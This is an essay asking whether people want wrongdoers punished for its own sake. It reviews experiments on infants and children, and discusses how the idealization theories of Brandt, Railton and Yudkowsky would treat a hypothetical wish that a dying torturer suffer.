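Ann and Dan both gave up money to make someone else lose three times as much. The amount they paid shows how much they wanted to do this, but only their targets' behaviour gives any clue to why. Whom Fehr and Gächter's players punished, and how much, is therefore more informative about their motives than the fact that 84% of them punished at least once.

Antisocial punishment is good evidence that people often punish without trying to encourage cooperation. But it also weakens the inference that they want offenders to get what they deserve. Someone who punishes both free-riders and cooperators may be angry or competitive in both cases. She may even want other people to lose money for its own sake, which would not be a desire for retribution. She would still pass several tests that seem to reveal such a desire, because she would pay to punish strangers, do so in secret,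 and continue after learning that it would deter nobody.

To distinguish retribution from spite, researchers need to compare how people treat wrongdoers with how they treat people who have done nothing wrong. In Boston, students spent an average of 2.7 tokens punishing someone who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had, about 1 token when the gap was smaller, and almost nothing on people who had contributed more than they had. A general wish to hurt others can't explain that pattern, though a wish to deter free-riders could. Herrmann and colleagues' students in Muscat distinguished much less between low and high contributors, so their fines on free-riders are weaker evidence that they cared about what people deserved. Crockett and colleagues' punishers spent more on fining unfair trustees than fair ones even when the fines were secret and could not deter anyone, so spite alone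 cannot explain what they did.

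## Punishment by infants and young children

Adults have had decades to learn that punishment discourages wrongdoing and that people often admire those who punish, but babies haven't. If babies already want wrongdoers to suffer, that desire can't start from a calculation about preventing offences or improving their own reputation.

### What an early start would show

Psychologists study infants' reactions to wrongdoing mainly to find out whether morality is innate. *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* argues that people have an innate moral core that stays largely intact throughout life and shapes what they learn later. According to *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, some researchers have suggested, based on experiments and evolutionary models, that the wish to punish may itself be inherited.

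Evidence that infants punish would count most heavily against Baron's theory that children learn a rule about punishment from what their parents tell them, because a baby who can't yet understand speech can't have learned it that way.

Evidence that babies punish would not show that they want punishment for its own sake. Newborns grip any finger that touches their palm, but nobody thinks they value gripping. Punishing could be a similar response that evolved because it was useful. Adults may also punish for different reasons than they did as babies. If people only started punishing later in life, that would not show that they don't want punishment for its own sake, since sexual desire develops at puberty and people still want sex for its own sake.

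The children also have to be very young for their behavior to be evidence that people punish for its own sake. Twardawski and Hilbig (2020), in *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children*, cite a study in which children aged five to eight already expected punishment to stop an offender from misbehaving again. It was less clear whether they expected it to discourage onlookers. A five-year-old who punishes may therefore be trying to deter the offender.

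### Infants who side with a punisher

Hamlin, Wynn and colleagues (2011) tested whether babies ever prefer someone who behaves badly if the victim has also behaved badly, in *How infants and toddlers react to antisocial others*. National Geographic's *Infants prefer a nasty moose if it punishes an unhelpful elephant* describes their puppet shows. A duck tried to get a rattle out of a box. One elephant helped by lifting the lid, and another jumped on it and slammed it shut. Later each elephant dropped a ball, which one moose gave back and another stole. The babies then chose between the two moose.

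More than three-quarters of the five-month-olds chose the moose that gave the ball back, whichever elephant had dropped it. Most eight-month-olds did the same when the helpful elephant had dropped the ball, but they preferred the moose that stole the ball when the unhelpful elephant had dropped it. To check whether they were just matching one bad act with another, the researchers had the duck drop the ball instead. The babies had seen an elephant treat the duck badly, but they still preferred the moose that gave the ball back.

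The eight-month-olds evidently took into account how the elephant had behaved. But they may just have disliked it and therefore liked anyone who treated it badly, as a football fan likes whichever team beats his rivals. They could have done so without thinking that the elephant deserved to lose its ball.

Toddlers of 19 to 23 months watched a similar show with dogs. When the experimenter asked them to give one dog a treat, most chose the helpful dog, and when she asked them to take a treat away, most took it from the unhelpful one. Because the toddlers took treats at her request, their choices show which dog they would rather deprive, but not whether they wanted to deprive either.

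In *Selectivity in Toddlers’ Behavioral and Emotional Reactions to Prosocial and Antisocial Others*, 20-month-olds were more likely to withhold toys from puppets that had behaved badly than from puppets that had behaved well. But they were happier after giving than before, whichever puppet they gave to, so they did not seem to mind when a badly behaved puppet got something.

### Punishing with a look

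*Third-party punishment by preverbal infants* (Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2022) used an eye tracker to let eight-month-olds punish figures on a screen by looking at them. When a baby looked for half a second at one of two coloured shapes with eyes, a stone fell and crushed that shape. After ten trials, the baby watched a short film three times in which one shape repeatedly hit the other, then had ten more trials.

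The researchers ran this experiment twice, as Experiments 1 and 5, and ran three variations to test other explanations. Each experiment included 24 babies. In the table, a Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if the film changed how often babies looked at the aggressor as they are if it didn't. A factor below 1 favours no change.

| Experiment | What happened when the baby looked at a shape | Bayes factor |
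|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stone crushed it | 2.5 |
| 2 | Something fell on it softly | 0.27 |
| 3 | A stone crushed it only half the time | 0.25 |
| 4 | A stone crushed it, but the shapes in the film had no eyes and did not move by themselves | 0.60 |
| 5 | A stone crushed it (repeat of Experiment 1) | 24 |

Evidence of a change in where babies looked was weak in Experiment 1 but strong in the repeat. In the repeat, the odds that a baby would look at the aggressor rather than the victim were 2.4 times as high after the film as before. A baby who had looked at both equally often before the film would look at the aggressor about 70% of the time after it.

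Experiment 2 tested whether babies just find aggressors interesting to look at, Experiment 3 whether they looked at the aggressor because they expected a stone to hit it, and Experiment 4 whether they were reacting to an unpleasant collision rather than to an attack. These controls are less decisive than the table suggests. When Kanakogi and colleagues compared the experiments directly, the change in Experiment 4 was not reliably smaller than in Experiment 1 or 5, and the change in Experiment 2 was reliably smaller than in Experiment 5 but not than in Experiment 1. Some babies may still have seen the eyeless shapes as alive.

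Kanakogi and colleagues mention another possibility, that the babies wanted equal treatment, so that the aggressor would be squashed as the victim had been. The researchers also do not know whether the babies were aware of punishing anyone.

The design also leaves open the possibility that babies only wanted to spare the victim. Looking at a shape for half a second dropped a stone on it, so a baby who kept watching the shapes had to crush one of them, and could spare the victim by looking at the aggressor. The results of Experiments 2 and 3 fit this explanation too, because the victim needed no protection from something soft, and looking elsewhere did not reliably protect it from the stone.

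Kanakogi and colleagues conclude that the primary motives for punishment are probably intrinsic, meaning that they do not come from cultural learning or from a desire for benefits such as a better reputation. This is reasonable if the babies really were punishing, but it does not show that they wanted punishment for its own sake. A baby might have wanted the aggressor crushed to stop it from hitting.

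### A failed replication

Research on how babies judge others grew rapidly after a 2007 experiment by Hamlin and colleagues. Babies watched one character push a climber up a hill and another push it down, and they preferred the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents. The study tested 1,018 babies and included 567, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Only 49% preferred the helper. In a comparison where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 56% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%.

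The failed replication tested only one scene, a struggle on a hill, which babies may find harder to follow than a slammed lid. *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis updated after that replication, combined 181 results from 4,036 children up to 32 months old. It estimated that 64% prefer characters who help, comfort or share fairly to characters who do the opposite. Studies with more children found smaller effects, which often means that small studies overestimate the effect, but the meta-analysis found no evidence of publication bias.

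Lucca and colleagues' findings make Hamlin and colleagues' moose experiment less convincing, because it also relied on babies telling helpers from hinderers and then choosing between puppets. They affect Kanakogi and colleagues' experiment less, because those babies watched one shape hit another, which may be easier to understand than hindering, and the researchers recorded where the babies looked rather than which puppet they chose. But that result came from 48 babies in one new task and needs its own large replication. Lucca and colleagues' findings don't bear directly on older children, whose punishment is also easier to recognise.

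### Paying to punish at six

In *Costly third-party punishment in young children*, McAuliffe, Jordan and Warneken (2015) showed five- and six-year-olds ways of dividing resources between two absent, anonymous children. The participants could accept or reject each division, and sometimes had to give up something of their own to reject it. Six-year-olds rejected unfair divisions more often than fair ones, but five-year-olds did not. The participants were less willing to reject a division when they had to give something up to do so.

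If babies punish, it is surprising that five-year-olds treated fair and unfair divisions alike. Hitting may be easier to recognise as wrong than unfair sharing is, and Kanakogi and colleagues chose it partly because they expected babies to notice it. It is also possible that the babies were not punishing. Either way, research on babies who look at aggressors can't explain why six-year-olds accept a loss to punish selfishness.

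Six-year-olds also have some reason to expect approval for punishing. Marshall and McAuliffe report in *Children as assessors and agents of third-party punishment* that children think well of those who punish wrongdoers. The two absent children would not know who had rejected the division, but a child might still want to impress the experimenter.

*Children across societies punish unfairness* describes a 2025 study of more than 500 children aged 5 to 15 in Canada, India, Peru, Uganda, the United States and Vanuatu. Each participant could accept or reject the way another child had divided six sweets between himself and a peer. If the participant rejected the division, neither the divider nor the peer got any sweets. Children in all six countries rejected selfish divisions more often than equal ones, even when they had to give up a sweet of their own to do so.

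The researchers argue that a behaviour found relatively early in such different societies is likely to be a basic part of human nature. But a 15-year-old has had plenty of time to learn about deterrence and reputation, so a result for the whole group is only weak evidence about how the behaviour starts. Children can also learn to punish by copying others, according to research cited in *Cognitive and affective processes in children’s third-party punishment* (Arini, Bocarejo Aljure and colleagues, 2025).

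Rejecting a division left both the child and the peer with no sweets, so the children were not trying to get the peer more. They may have wanted the two to end up equal.

### Giving things back

When children can help the victim, they often do that instead of making the offender worse off. Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Restorative Justice in Children*, seated German children at a turntable with puppets. In one version, a puppet pulled a rope to turn the table and take toys or biscuits from another puppet or from the child. The child could then pull a rope that moved the goods into a "cave" where nobody could reach them.

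Three-year-olds and five-year-olds moved the goods into the cave as often when a puppet had lost them as when the children themselves had. Both groups did so less when one puppet had let the other take them. The children may not have been punishing theft, because they intervened for a puppet about as often when there was no thief to punish, either because a stranger had moved its goods to someone who had done nothing wrong or because the goods had ended up in front of an empty seat. Only the five-year-olds, when they were the victims, clearly intervened more after a theft than after a loss that benefited nobody.

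In a second experiment, 48 other three-year-olds could turn the table in either direction. They usually returned the goods to the owner, and when the owner was a puppet, they used the cave only once. Riedl and colleagues conclude that preschool children act out of concern for the victim, rather than to deter or take revenge.

Three-year-olds don't seem to have cared much about what anyone deserved to lose, since they reacted much the same way when there was no thief. The children's preference for giving things back is weaker evidence for this, because a thief loses the goods whether they go into the cave or back to the owner. A child who wanted both to help the victim and to deprive the thief should also have returned the goods.

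### Accidents and failed attempts

What an offender deserves usually depends on what they meant to do, but young children often respond to the outcome instead. According to Arini and colleagues, children aged four to seven in one study treated unequal divisions alike whether they came from chance or bad intentions. In another, even adolescents up to 15 punished on behalf of others according to outcomes alone.

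In a simpler task, Arini and colleagues had 123 children in Colombia and Spain, aged 5 to 11, referee a computer game in which teammates were supposed to share ten bombs equally and help each other collect gems. The players were recordings, but 90% of the children thought they were real. In one recording, a player meant to share the bombs equally but kept seven by mistake. In another, a player tried to keep seven but accidentally shared them equally. The children could ban misbehaving players from the game for anything from a minute to a day.

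From about age seven, children punished failed attempts more harshly than accidents. A dislike of inequality can't explain this, because the failed attempt left the players equal and the accident didn't, so the older children seem to have cared about what a player deserved. But a referee who wanted to prevent cheating would make the same distinction, because someone who tried to cheat is more likely to cheat later than someone who caused an accident.

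The children also punished players more for abandoning a teammate than for sharing unfairly. As the children got older, they became more lenient towards unfairness but not towards disloyalty. Arini and colleagues suggest that culture influences which wrongs children take most seriously.

### Hidden punishment by children

Twardawski and Hilbig tested 238 German schoolchildren aged 9 to 12 with an adapted version of Crockett and colleagues' hidden-fine game, to separate retribution from deterrence. They asked each child to imagine being in a chatroom with strangers. A distributor had ten piggy banks, each containing an unknown number of coins, and gave some of them to a receiver. The child then opened all the banks and could spend up to ten coins on fining the distributor, who lost two coins for each coin the child spent.

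As in the adult game, the distributor could not tell from his remaining coins whether the child had fined him. The researchers varied who would learn about the fine. They also included a round in which the distributor fairly gave away half his banks but was lucky with the rest. In every round, the distributor had 24 coins before any fine, the receiver had 6 and the child had 10.

| Round | Distributor's behaviour | Who learned of the fine | Average coins spent |
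|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Control | Fair but lucky | Nobody | 4.55 |
| 2. Hidden | Unfair | Nobody | 5.10 |
| 3. Private | Unfair | The distributor | 6.18 |
| 4. Public | Unfair | A bystander | 6.38 |

Twardawski and Hilbig attribute the extra 0.55 coins in the hidden round to retribution, because the distributor had been unfair and the fine could not influence anyone. They attribute the larger increases in the private and public rounds to special and general deterrence. By these measures, the 10-year-olds wanted both retribution and deterrence, but deterrence made about twice as much difference.

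In the control round, the children spent almost half their coins fining somebody who had done nothing wrong, nearly 90% as much as they spent on secretly fining someone who had been unfair. They may have disliked the inequality, or fined him because the game gave them nothing else to do. Without the control round, all of the secret fine would have looked like retribution. But comparing the two fines could also underestimate retribution, because a child who takes nine coins from an unfair distributor to reduce inequality may feel that the distributor has now lost as much as he deserves.

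Every child played the rounds in the same order, and average spending rose with each round. Some of the increase may have come from the children growing used to the game or feeling that each new rule called for a different answer. The coins were also imaginary, so the children weren't giving up anything real.

The hidden round is more informative than most because the researchers explained to the children that a hidden fine could not teach the distributor a lesson, which comes close to a correction test. The children still spent more to fine the unfair distributor than the lucky one, which counts against the idea that they were following a rule of thumb about deterrence. But the researchers did not check whether the children had understood, because they didn't want the game to feel like a school test. The children rated the tasks as easy to understand, at 4.4 out of 5 on average.

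A wish to hurt the distributor's feelings might explain the extra spending in the private round, but not in the public round, when only the bystander knew. Some children may have wanted to look fair to the bystander, even though the researchers had told them they were anonymous.

Marshall, Yudkin and Crockett (2021), in *Children punish third parties to satisfy both consequentialist and retributive motives*, found that young children punished when punishment could serve only retribution, but considerably more when it could also have good consequences. Crockett says in Neuroscience News' *Children More Willing to Punish if the Wrongdoer Is ‘Taught a Lesson’* that young children have "a taste for retribution" but also value the social benefits of punishment.

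Not every study finds that taste so early. In one that Twardawski and Hilbig describe, children assigned unpopular tasks to others. They shared the tasks out equally until about age 8 to 10, when they started to assign them according to what each person deserved, as adults do.

### Whether children enjoy punishing

The young referees in Arini and colleagues' study did not expect punishing to feel good, so they probably did not punish for enjoyment. They rated how punishing would feel, then how it had felt after their first and last decisions, on a scale from −5 (very bad) to +5 (very good). The average was −0.3, which did not differ reliably from zero, and it hardly changed over time. The adults in Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert's experiments on revenge, by contrast, expected punishing to feel good.

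Some children enjoyed punishing and others disliked it, but the average makes expected pleasure an unlikely reason for most of the punishment. Arini and colleagues suggest that children see punishing as a moral duty. But the experimenters had made the children referees, so they may have banned cheats because that is a referee's job.

Marshall and colleagues' participants also reported more sadness and less happiness when they punished than when they didn't. In Arini, Wiggs and Kenward (2021), *Motivations for children's third party punishment*, British children were more likely to say they had not enjoyed punishing when the punishment was real than when it was pretend. A 2023 study by Arini and others also let children compensate victims. The children reported some enjoyment of punishing but enjoyed compensating more.

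Mendes and colleagues (2018) found that preschool children would give something up to watch someone punish a character who had mistreated them, and that they both smiled and frowned as they watched. This suggests that wronged children want to see the offender punished, although what they gave up let them watch the punishment and did not bring it about. The children may also have wanted revenge because they were the victims, so the finding does not show whether they would want someone punished for mistreating a stranger.

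Anger also seems to play a smaller part in children's punishment on behalf of others than in adults'. Arini and colleagues cite experiments in which making people angry increased such punishment among adolescents and adults but not among children. When the participants were the victims, anger increased punishment at every age. If adults punish people who wrong strangers out of anger, they probably haven't simply kept that motive from early childhood.

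### Whether the earliest punishment is moral

*Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026, *Perspectives on Psychological Science*) argues that punishment on behalf of others starts as a moral response. Young children give something up to punish, often when they can't gain a better reputation or any other benefit. The article attributes this to egalitarian norms, retribution and a wish to relieve the victim's distress. It argues that concern for reputation and self-protection appears only later.

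The evidence that children respond to deterrence does not contradict this. A child who teaches a stranger not to be selfish may be trying to help the stranger's next partner, which is a moral aim and brings the child no benefit. Riedl and colleagues' results are also some evidence against self-protection as the motive. If three-year-olds had intervened for a puppet mainly because a thief had just robbed them too, it should have mattered whether the thief robbed them or the puppet first, but it didn't.

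It is harder to show that reputation affects punishment only when children are older. Arini and colleagues tried to vary whether their referees had an audience, but the children's answers showed that this had failed. Most young children in these experiments also punish in front of an adult, and they have learned from adults that unfairness is wrong. A clearer test would compare how children of different ages punish with an audience and when they believe nobody will ever see, to find the age at which an audience starts to make a difference.

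Even if the article is right, only one of the three moral motives it lists, retribution, is a desire to punish for its own sake. A child who wants equality should be just as happy to give the victim more sweets as to punish, and a child who wants to relieve the victim's distress has no reason to punish once the victim is content. The turntable experiment ended each trial as soon as the three-year-old had moved the goods. If the researchers had then let the child take one of the thief's own toys, they could have learned whether the child still wanted the thief to lose something after the victim had everything back.

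## Whether idealized values would keep the desire to punish

People sometimes want things only because they are mistaken or confused, or because they have a feeling they wish they didn't have. Some philosophers therefore hold that what a person really values is what she would want once those faults were corrected. Working this out is called idealization, or extrapolation. It goes further than the correction test, in which an experimenter tells someone one fact about one punishment, because an idealized person has all the relevant facts, enough time to think about them and, in some versions, a better character.

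Suppose Martha reads about a man who tortured a stranger thirty years ago and escaped punishment. He is now dying in a hospice, paralysed and without visitors. Martha wants a nurse to water down his painkillers so that he suffers for what he did. Nobody else would know, and he would think the pain was part of his illness. His suffering could not deter or protect anyone, teach him anything, or improve Martha's reputation. He is already much worse off than she is, so making him suffer would not reduce inequality between them either.

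Martha might want this because she wrongly believes that the nurse will talk and that other torturers will hear of it. She might be following a heuristic about deterrence without noticing that it doesn't apply here. Or she might value his suffering for its own sake.

### Facing the facts repeatedly

The American philosopher Richard Brandt set out one procedure for testing desires in his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right time. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, though it isn't a treatment that therapists offer. He excluded moral language, rewards, relaxation and the influence of prestigious people because these could bring in somebody else's values. He considered a desire rational if it would survive the procedure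 and irrational otherwise.

Nobody would tell Martha that her wish was cruel. She would picture the man unable to lift his head, the nurse keeping the secret, torturers elsewhere carrying on as before, and what the man did to his victim.

If Martha wanted him to suffer only because she thought others would hear of it, she would soon stop wanting it. If she was following a heuristic, her wish would probably weaken as she kept noticing how this case differs from those she learned from. But Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that nothing can remove them, and he counted these as rational. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater's desire would then be rational if knowing the dangers did nothing to reduce it. By Brandt's standard, Martha's wish could be rational even if it were only a stubborn habit.

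Brandt defined an intrinsic desire as one that would persist if the person put its consequences out of mind. This definition doesn't separate an intrinsic desire to punish from a heuristic either. Someone who follows a heuristic about punishment isn't thinking about consequences anyway, so her desire could pass as intrinsic.

The procedure might also remove a terminal value. A medical student who sees blood every day may stop finding it disgusting without learning that her disgust was a mistake. Martha might picture the man's pain so often that she could no longer bear to want it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes Brandt's reply to the related worry that his method could condition people out of too many desires. He said a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reminders would actually diminish it. The book objects that this is still a claim about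 what would happen in imagined circumstances. A definition therefore can't settle whether Martha's wish would fade.

Sennett suggests three categories instead of two. A desire would be irrational if the procedure changed it, rational if the procedure created or strengthened it, and non-rational if the procedure had no effect. Martha's wish would then count as rational only if the procedure strengthened it, which might happen if she vividly imagined the torture.

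### A fully informed adviser

The philosopher Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines a version of a person who knows everything about himself and his circumstances and makes no mistakes about how to achieve his aims. For Railton, a person's good is whatever this adviser would want to want if he were in that person's position. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. His adviser, Lonnie-Plus, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

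Lonnie then happens to drink some 7-Up and feels better. After several such trips, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why they help. Suppose he later has an illness that 7-Up can't relieve. If he wants it only to get well, Lonnie-Plus will tell him not to bother. If he has come to love the taste, Lonnie-Plus may tell him to drink it anyway. Martha's wish to see wrongdoers suffer could have developed either way.

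However, Martha-Plus advises on what is good for Martha, not on what the man deserves. She would know that people who take revenge often keep brooding about the offender. She might want Martha to forget the man for her own peace of mind, even if Martha-Plus still thinks he deserves to suffer. She might also want Martha to keep a crude rule about punishing wrongdoers, because Martha would make worse mistakes if she judged every case separately. Martha-Plus could therefore recommend giving up a terminal value or keeping a heuristic.

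Railton did not expect full information to remove every ugly desire. He allowed that some people might need repulsive things to flourish. He would rather call cruel desires morally bad than insist that satisfying them could never be good for anyone.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the adviser is better at explaining why we should want means than why we should want ends. Lonnie should want clear liquids because he wants to be well, but it is harder to say why a man called David should want to hear music for its own sake. If the reason is that David already loves music, the adviser is relying on David's present desires. If the reason is that a fully informed David would love it, this may not matter to the actual David, who might feel nothing when he hears it. Likewise, if Martha-Plus wants the man to suffer only because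 Martha already does, her advice adds nothing. If Martha-Plus no longer wants him to suffer, Martha can ask why she should take that advice.

### Becoming the people we wish we were

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed idealized values as the goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, and then act on the wishes they would share. He meant this as a starting point, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better, and said he might scrap the idea within a year.

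Knowing more corrects false beliefs. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in a sense he wants box B. Thinking faster should give Fred time to notice where a heuristic fails.

Becoming the people we wish we were could also change what we want for its own sake. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count killing Steve among the things Fred would want after extrapolation.

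If Martha wishes she were free of hatred, her desire might disappear in the same way. But she might think a decent person should want torturers to suffer, and be ashamed that her anger is fading. Becoming the person she wishes she were would then make her desire stronger. Yudkowsky considered having the AI extrapolate people's compassion and leave out their hatred. He decided against this because the judgment that compassion is better than hatred also comes from people, and he wanted the AI to extrapolate that judgment too.

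| Procedure | Desire based on a false belief | Habit or heuristic | Terminal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy | Disappears | Disappears if repeated reminders can weaken it; otherwise counts as rational | Stays unless the reminders weaken it |
| Railton's adviser | Advises against it | Advises against it unless following the rule is better for the person overall | Usually supports it, unless having it is bad for the person |
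| Yudkowsky's extrapolation | Disappears | Disappears if the person notices that it fails or wishes she didn't have it | Stays unless the person wishes she didn't have it or reflection changes it |

### The argument for removal

Someone might argue that idealization would remove the desire for pointless punishment as follows:

1. The desire to punish is a heuristic for deterrence.
2. Idealization shows people where the heuristic fails.
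3. People drop a heuristic where they see that it fails.
4. So idealized people would not want punishment that prevents nothing.

The conclusion follows only if the desire to punish is entirely a heuristic. In the earlier formula, better information corrects *n*, the number of offences a person expects a punishment to prevent, but it doesn't directly change *d*, the value she places on the offender getting what he deserves.

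Calling the desire a heuristic could mean that it began as one or that it still works as one. The argument needs the second meaning, because people can come to want something for its own sake after first wanting it as a means, as Lonnie might with 7-Up. Baron's overgeneralization theory suggests that the desire still works as a heuristic in many people. But Crockett and colleagues' results with hidden fines suggest that some people are not just following a rule about deterrence.

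The desire to punish could also be a heuristic for winning approval. Martha's wish would then still disappear once she saw that nobody would know, but an idealized person might want a public punishment that deterred nobody, because it could win her approval.

Whether idealization shows people where the heuristic fails depends on the procedure. Brandt's uses only the available information, which may not show where it fails. For example, a supporter of executions could vividly picture all the inconclusive research on them and still hope that they save lives. Railton's adviser is fully informed and would know whether executions save lives.

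Full information might also show that a desire to punish is more useful than it seems. If Frank is right that people hesitate to cheat someone who can't be bargained out of revenge, Martha might have good reason to keep her desire to punish and accept that it will sometimes make her want pointless suffering. But its general usefulness would not give her a reason to harm the man in the hospice.

The premise that people drop a heuristic where they see it fail is ambiguous. If a heuristic is defined as a rule people would drop on seeing it fail, the premise is true by definition. But then we can't know that the desire to punish is a heuristic until we know whether people would drop it, which is what the argument was meant to establish. If a heuristic is instead any rule that people learned because it usually works, the premise is a psychological claim that is sometimes false, as with the stubborn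 childhood desires Brandt describes. Martha might agree that her rule is useless here and still want to follow it. Brandt would call her desire rational if it survived, whereas Yudkowsky's procedure would remove it if she wished to be rid of it.

### Wanting desert after seeing that it prevents nothing

Some people have thought about punishment that prevents nothing and concluded that they should still want it. Kant argued that islanders about to disband their society should first execute the last murderer in their prison, even though the execution couldn't help keep order there. He held that if they let the murderer live, they would share responsibility for a violation of justice. They would be guilty only if letting him live were already wrong, so avoiding guilt is not a separate benefit of the execution.

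A retributivist can want every murderer punished and still prefer a world without murderers, so idealized values could keep this view without favoring more punishment overall. Kant wrote in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that punishment would become rarer as laws improved, and that under perfect arrangements none would be needed.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends retributivism with a more detailed case in his 1987 essay *The Moral Worth of Retribution*. He imagines a man convicted of rape and robbery who is no longer dangerous, because an accident has dampened his sexual desires and an inheritance has left him with no need to rob. The state could also pretend to punish him without anyone finding out, which would deter others as well as real punishment would. Moore thinks the man should still be punished, because he deserves it.

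Moore's readers might agree with him only because they hate rapists, as Fred hates Steve. Moore takes this worry seriously, since resentment and cruelty can lie behind a demand for justice, so he asks readers to imagine having committed a terrible crime themselves. He thinks that they would feel guilty, that guilt is a fitting response, and that it would lead them to judge that they deserved punishment. If he is right, Martha could lose all her hatred of the torturer and still want him to suffer, because she would think she deserved the same if she had done what he did.

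Guilt supports this less than Moore suggests. A guilty person may mainly want to undo the harm, apologise or become better, and may accept punishment as a way of showing remorse. She may also have learned as a child to expect punishment whenever she felt guilty, so guilt could be part of the same heuristic.

Kant and Moore are good evidence against the idea that people want pointless punishment only because they haven't noticed that it is pointless. If the two philosophers really had no other aim, they valued desert for its own sake, and more information about deterrence would give them no reason to stop. But neither was a fully idealized person, and philosophers can rationalize as Fred did.

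### Order of reflection

Martha's conclusion might depend on the order in which she learns the facts, even if she eventually learns all of them. Suppose she first studies the research on deterrence and decides that her wish for the man to suffer is left over from childhood. When she later reads his victim's diary and feels furious, she treats her anger as a lapse. If she had read the diary first, she might have resolved never to excuse such a man, and then considered the research irrelevant.

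Railton recognised this problem. He suggested that we can predict how a small change in belief would alter someone's desires, and that we might work out what their fully informed adviser would want by adding up many such changes. This works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he called "a big 'if'". He also noted that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so full information might largely determine what someone wants. But people with similar beliefs often have similar upbringings, which could explain their similar desires. Martha would also reach the same beliefs about the torturer by either route, but it isn't obvious that she would end up with the same wish.

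We can't settle the matter by asking Martha afterwards which order was better, because she will be glad of the order she followed, whether she read the research first and ended up forgiving or started with the diary and ended up unforgiving. We could ask Martha now how she would like to reflect, but she may be undecided. She may also want the man to suffer while wishing she didn't want that. Letting the second wish overrule the first would remove her desire to see him suffer, but both wishes are hers, so we would need a reason to give the second priority.

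These difficulties don't make every outcome equally likely. Perhaps almost every version of Martha would refuse to hurt an innocent patient, even if they disagreed about hurting the torturer. We would then learn something about her values from idealization, but not whether they include retribution.

### Whose values

Different people may also keep different desires. Henrich and colleagues found that willingness to punish a selfish stranger varied greatly between populations, and many of Claessens and colleagues' participants never paid to punish anyone. Idealization might reduce these differences by correcting false beliefs, but could preserve them if they come from different terminal values.

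Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. He expected many hatreds to cancel out, because two peoples who hate each other have conflicting wishes, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Retributive wishes may only partly cancel out. People on both sides of a war may share the wish that murderers suffer, but each side may think the murderers are on the other. The wish for a particular torturer to suffer might therefore gain more support than a wish for revenge on an enemy nation.

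Yudkowsky also worried that most people might turn out not to be kind, even after extrapolation. He imagined 80% of people approving rules that the other 20% would find horrible, such as letting anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He refused to rule out such results in advance, because that would impose the programmers' values on everyone else. At most, he would let someone inspect the outcome and switch the AI off. Retributivists might not see themselves as the unkind majority, since they could regard punishing a torturer as part of caring about his victim.

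He first proposed that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. In the same essay, he then left it to people's extrapolated wishes whether to adopt these rules. If those wishes adopted them, a determined minority could stop the AI from interfering with the torturer's painkillers, even if Martha and most other idealized people still wanted him to suffer.
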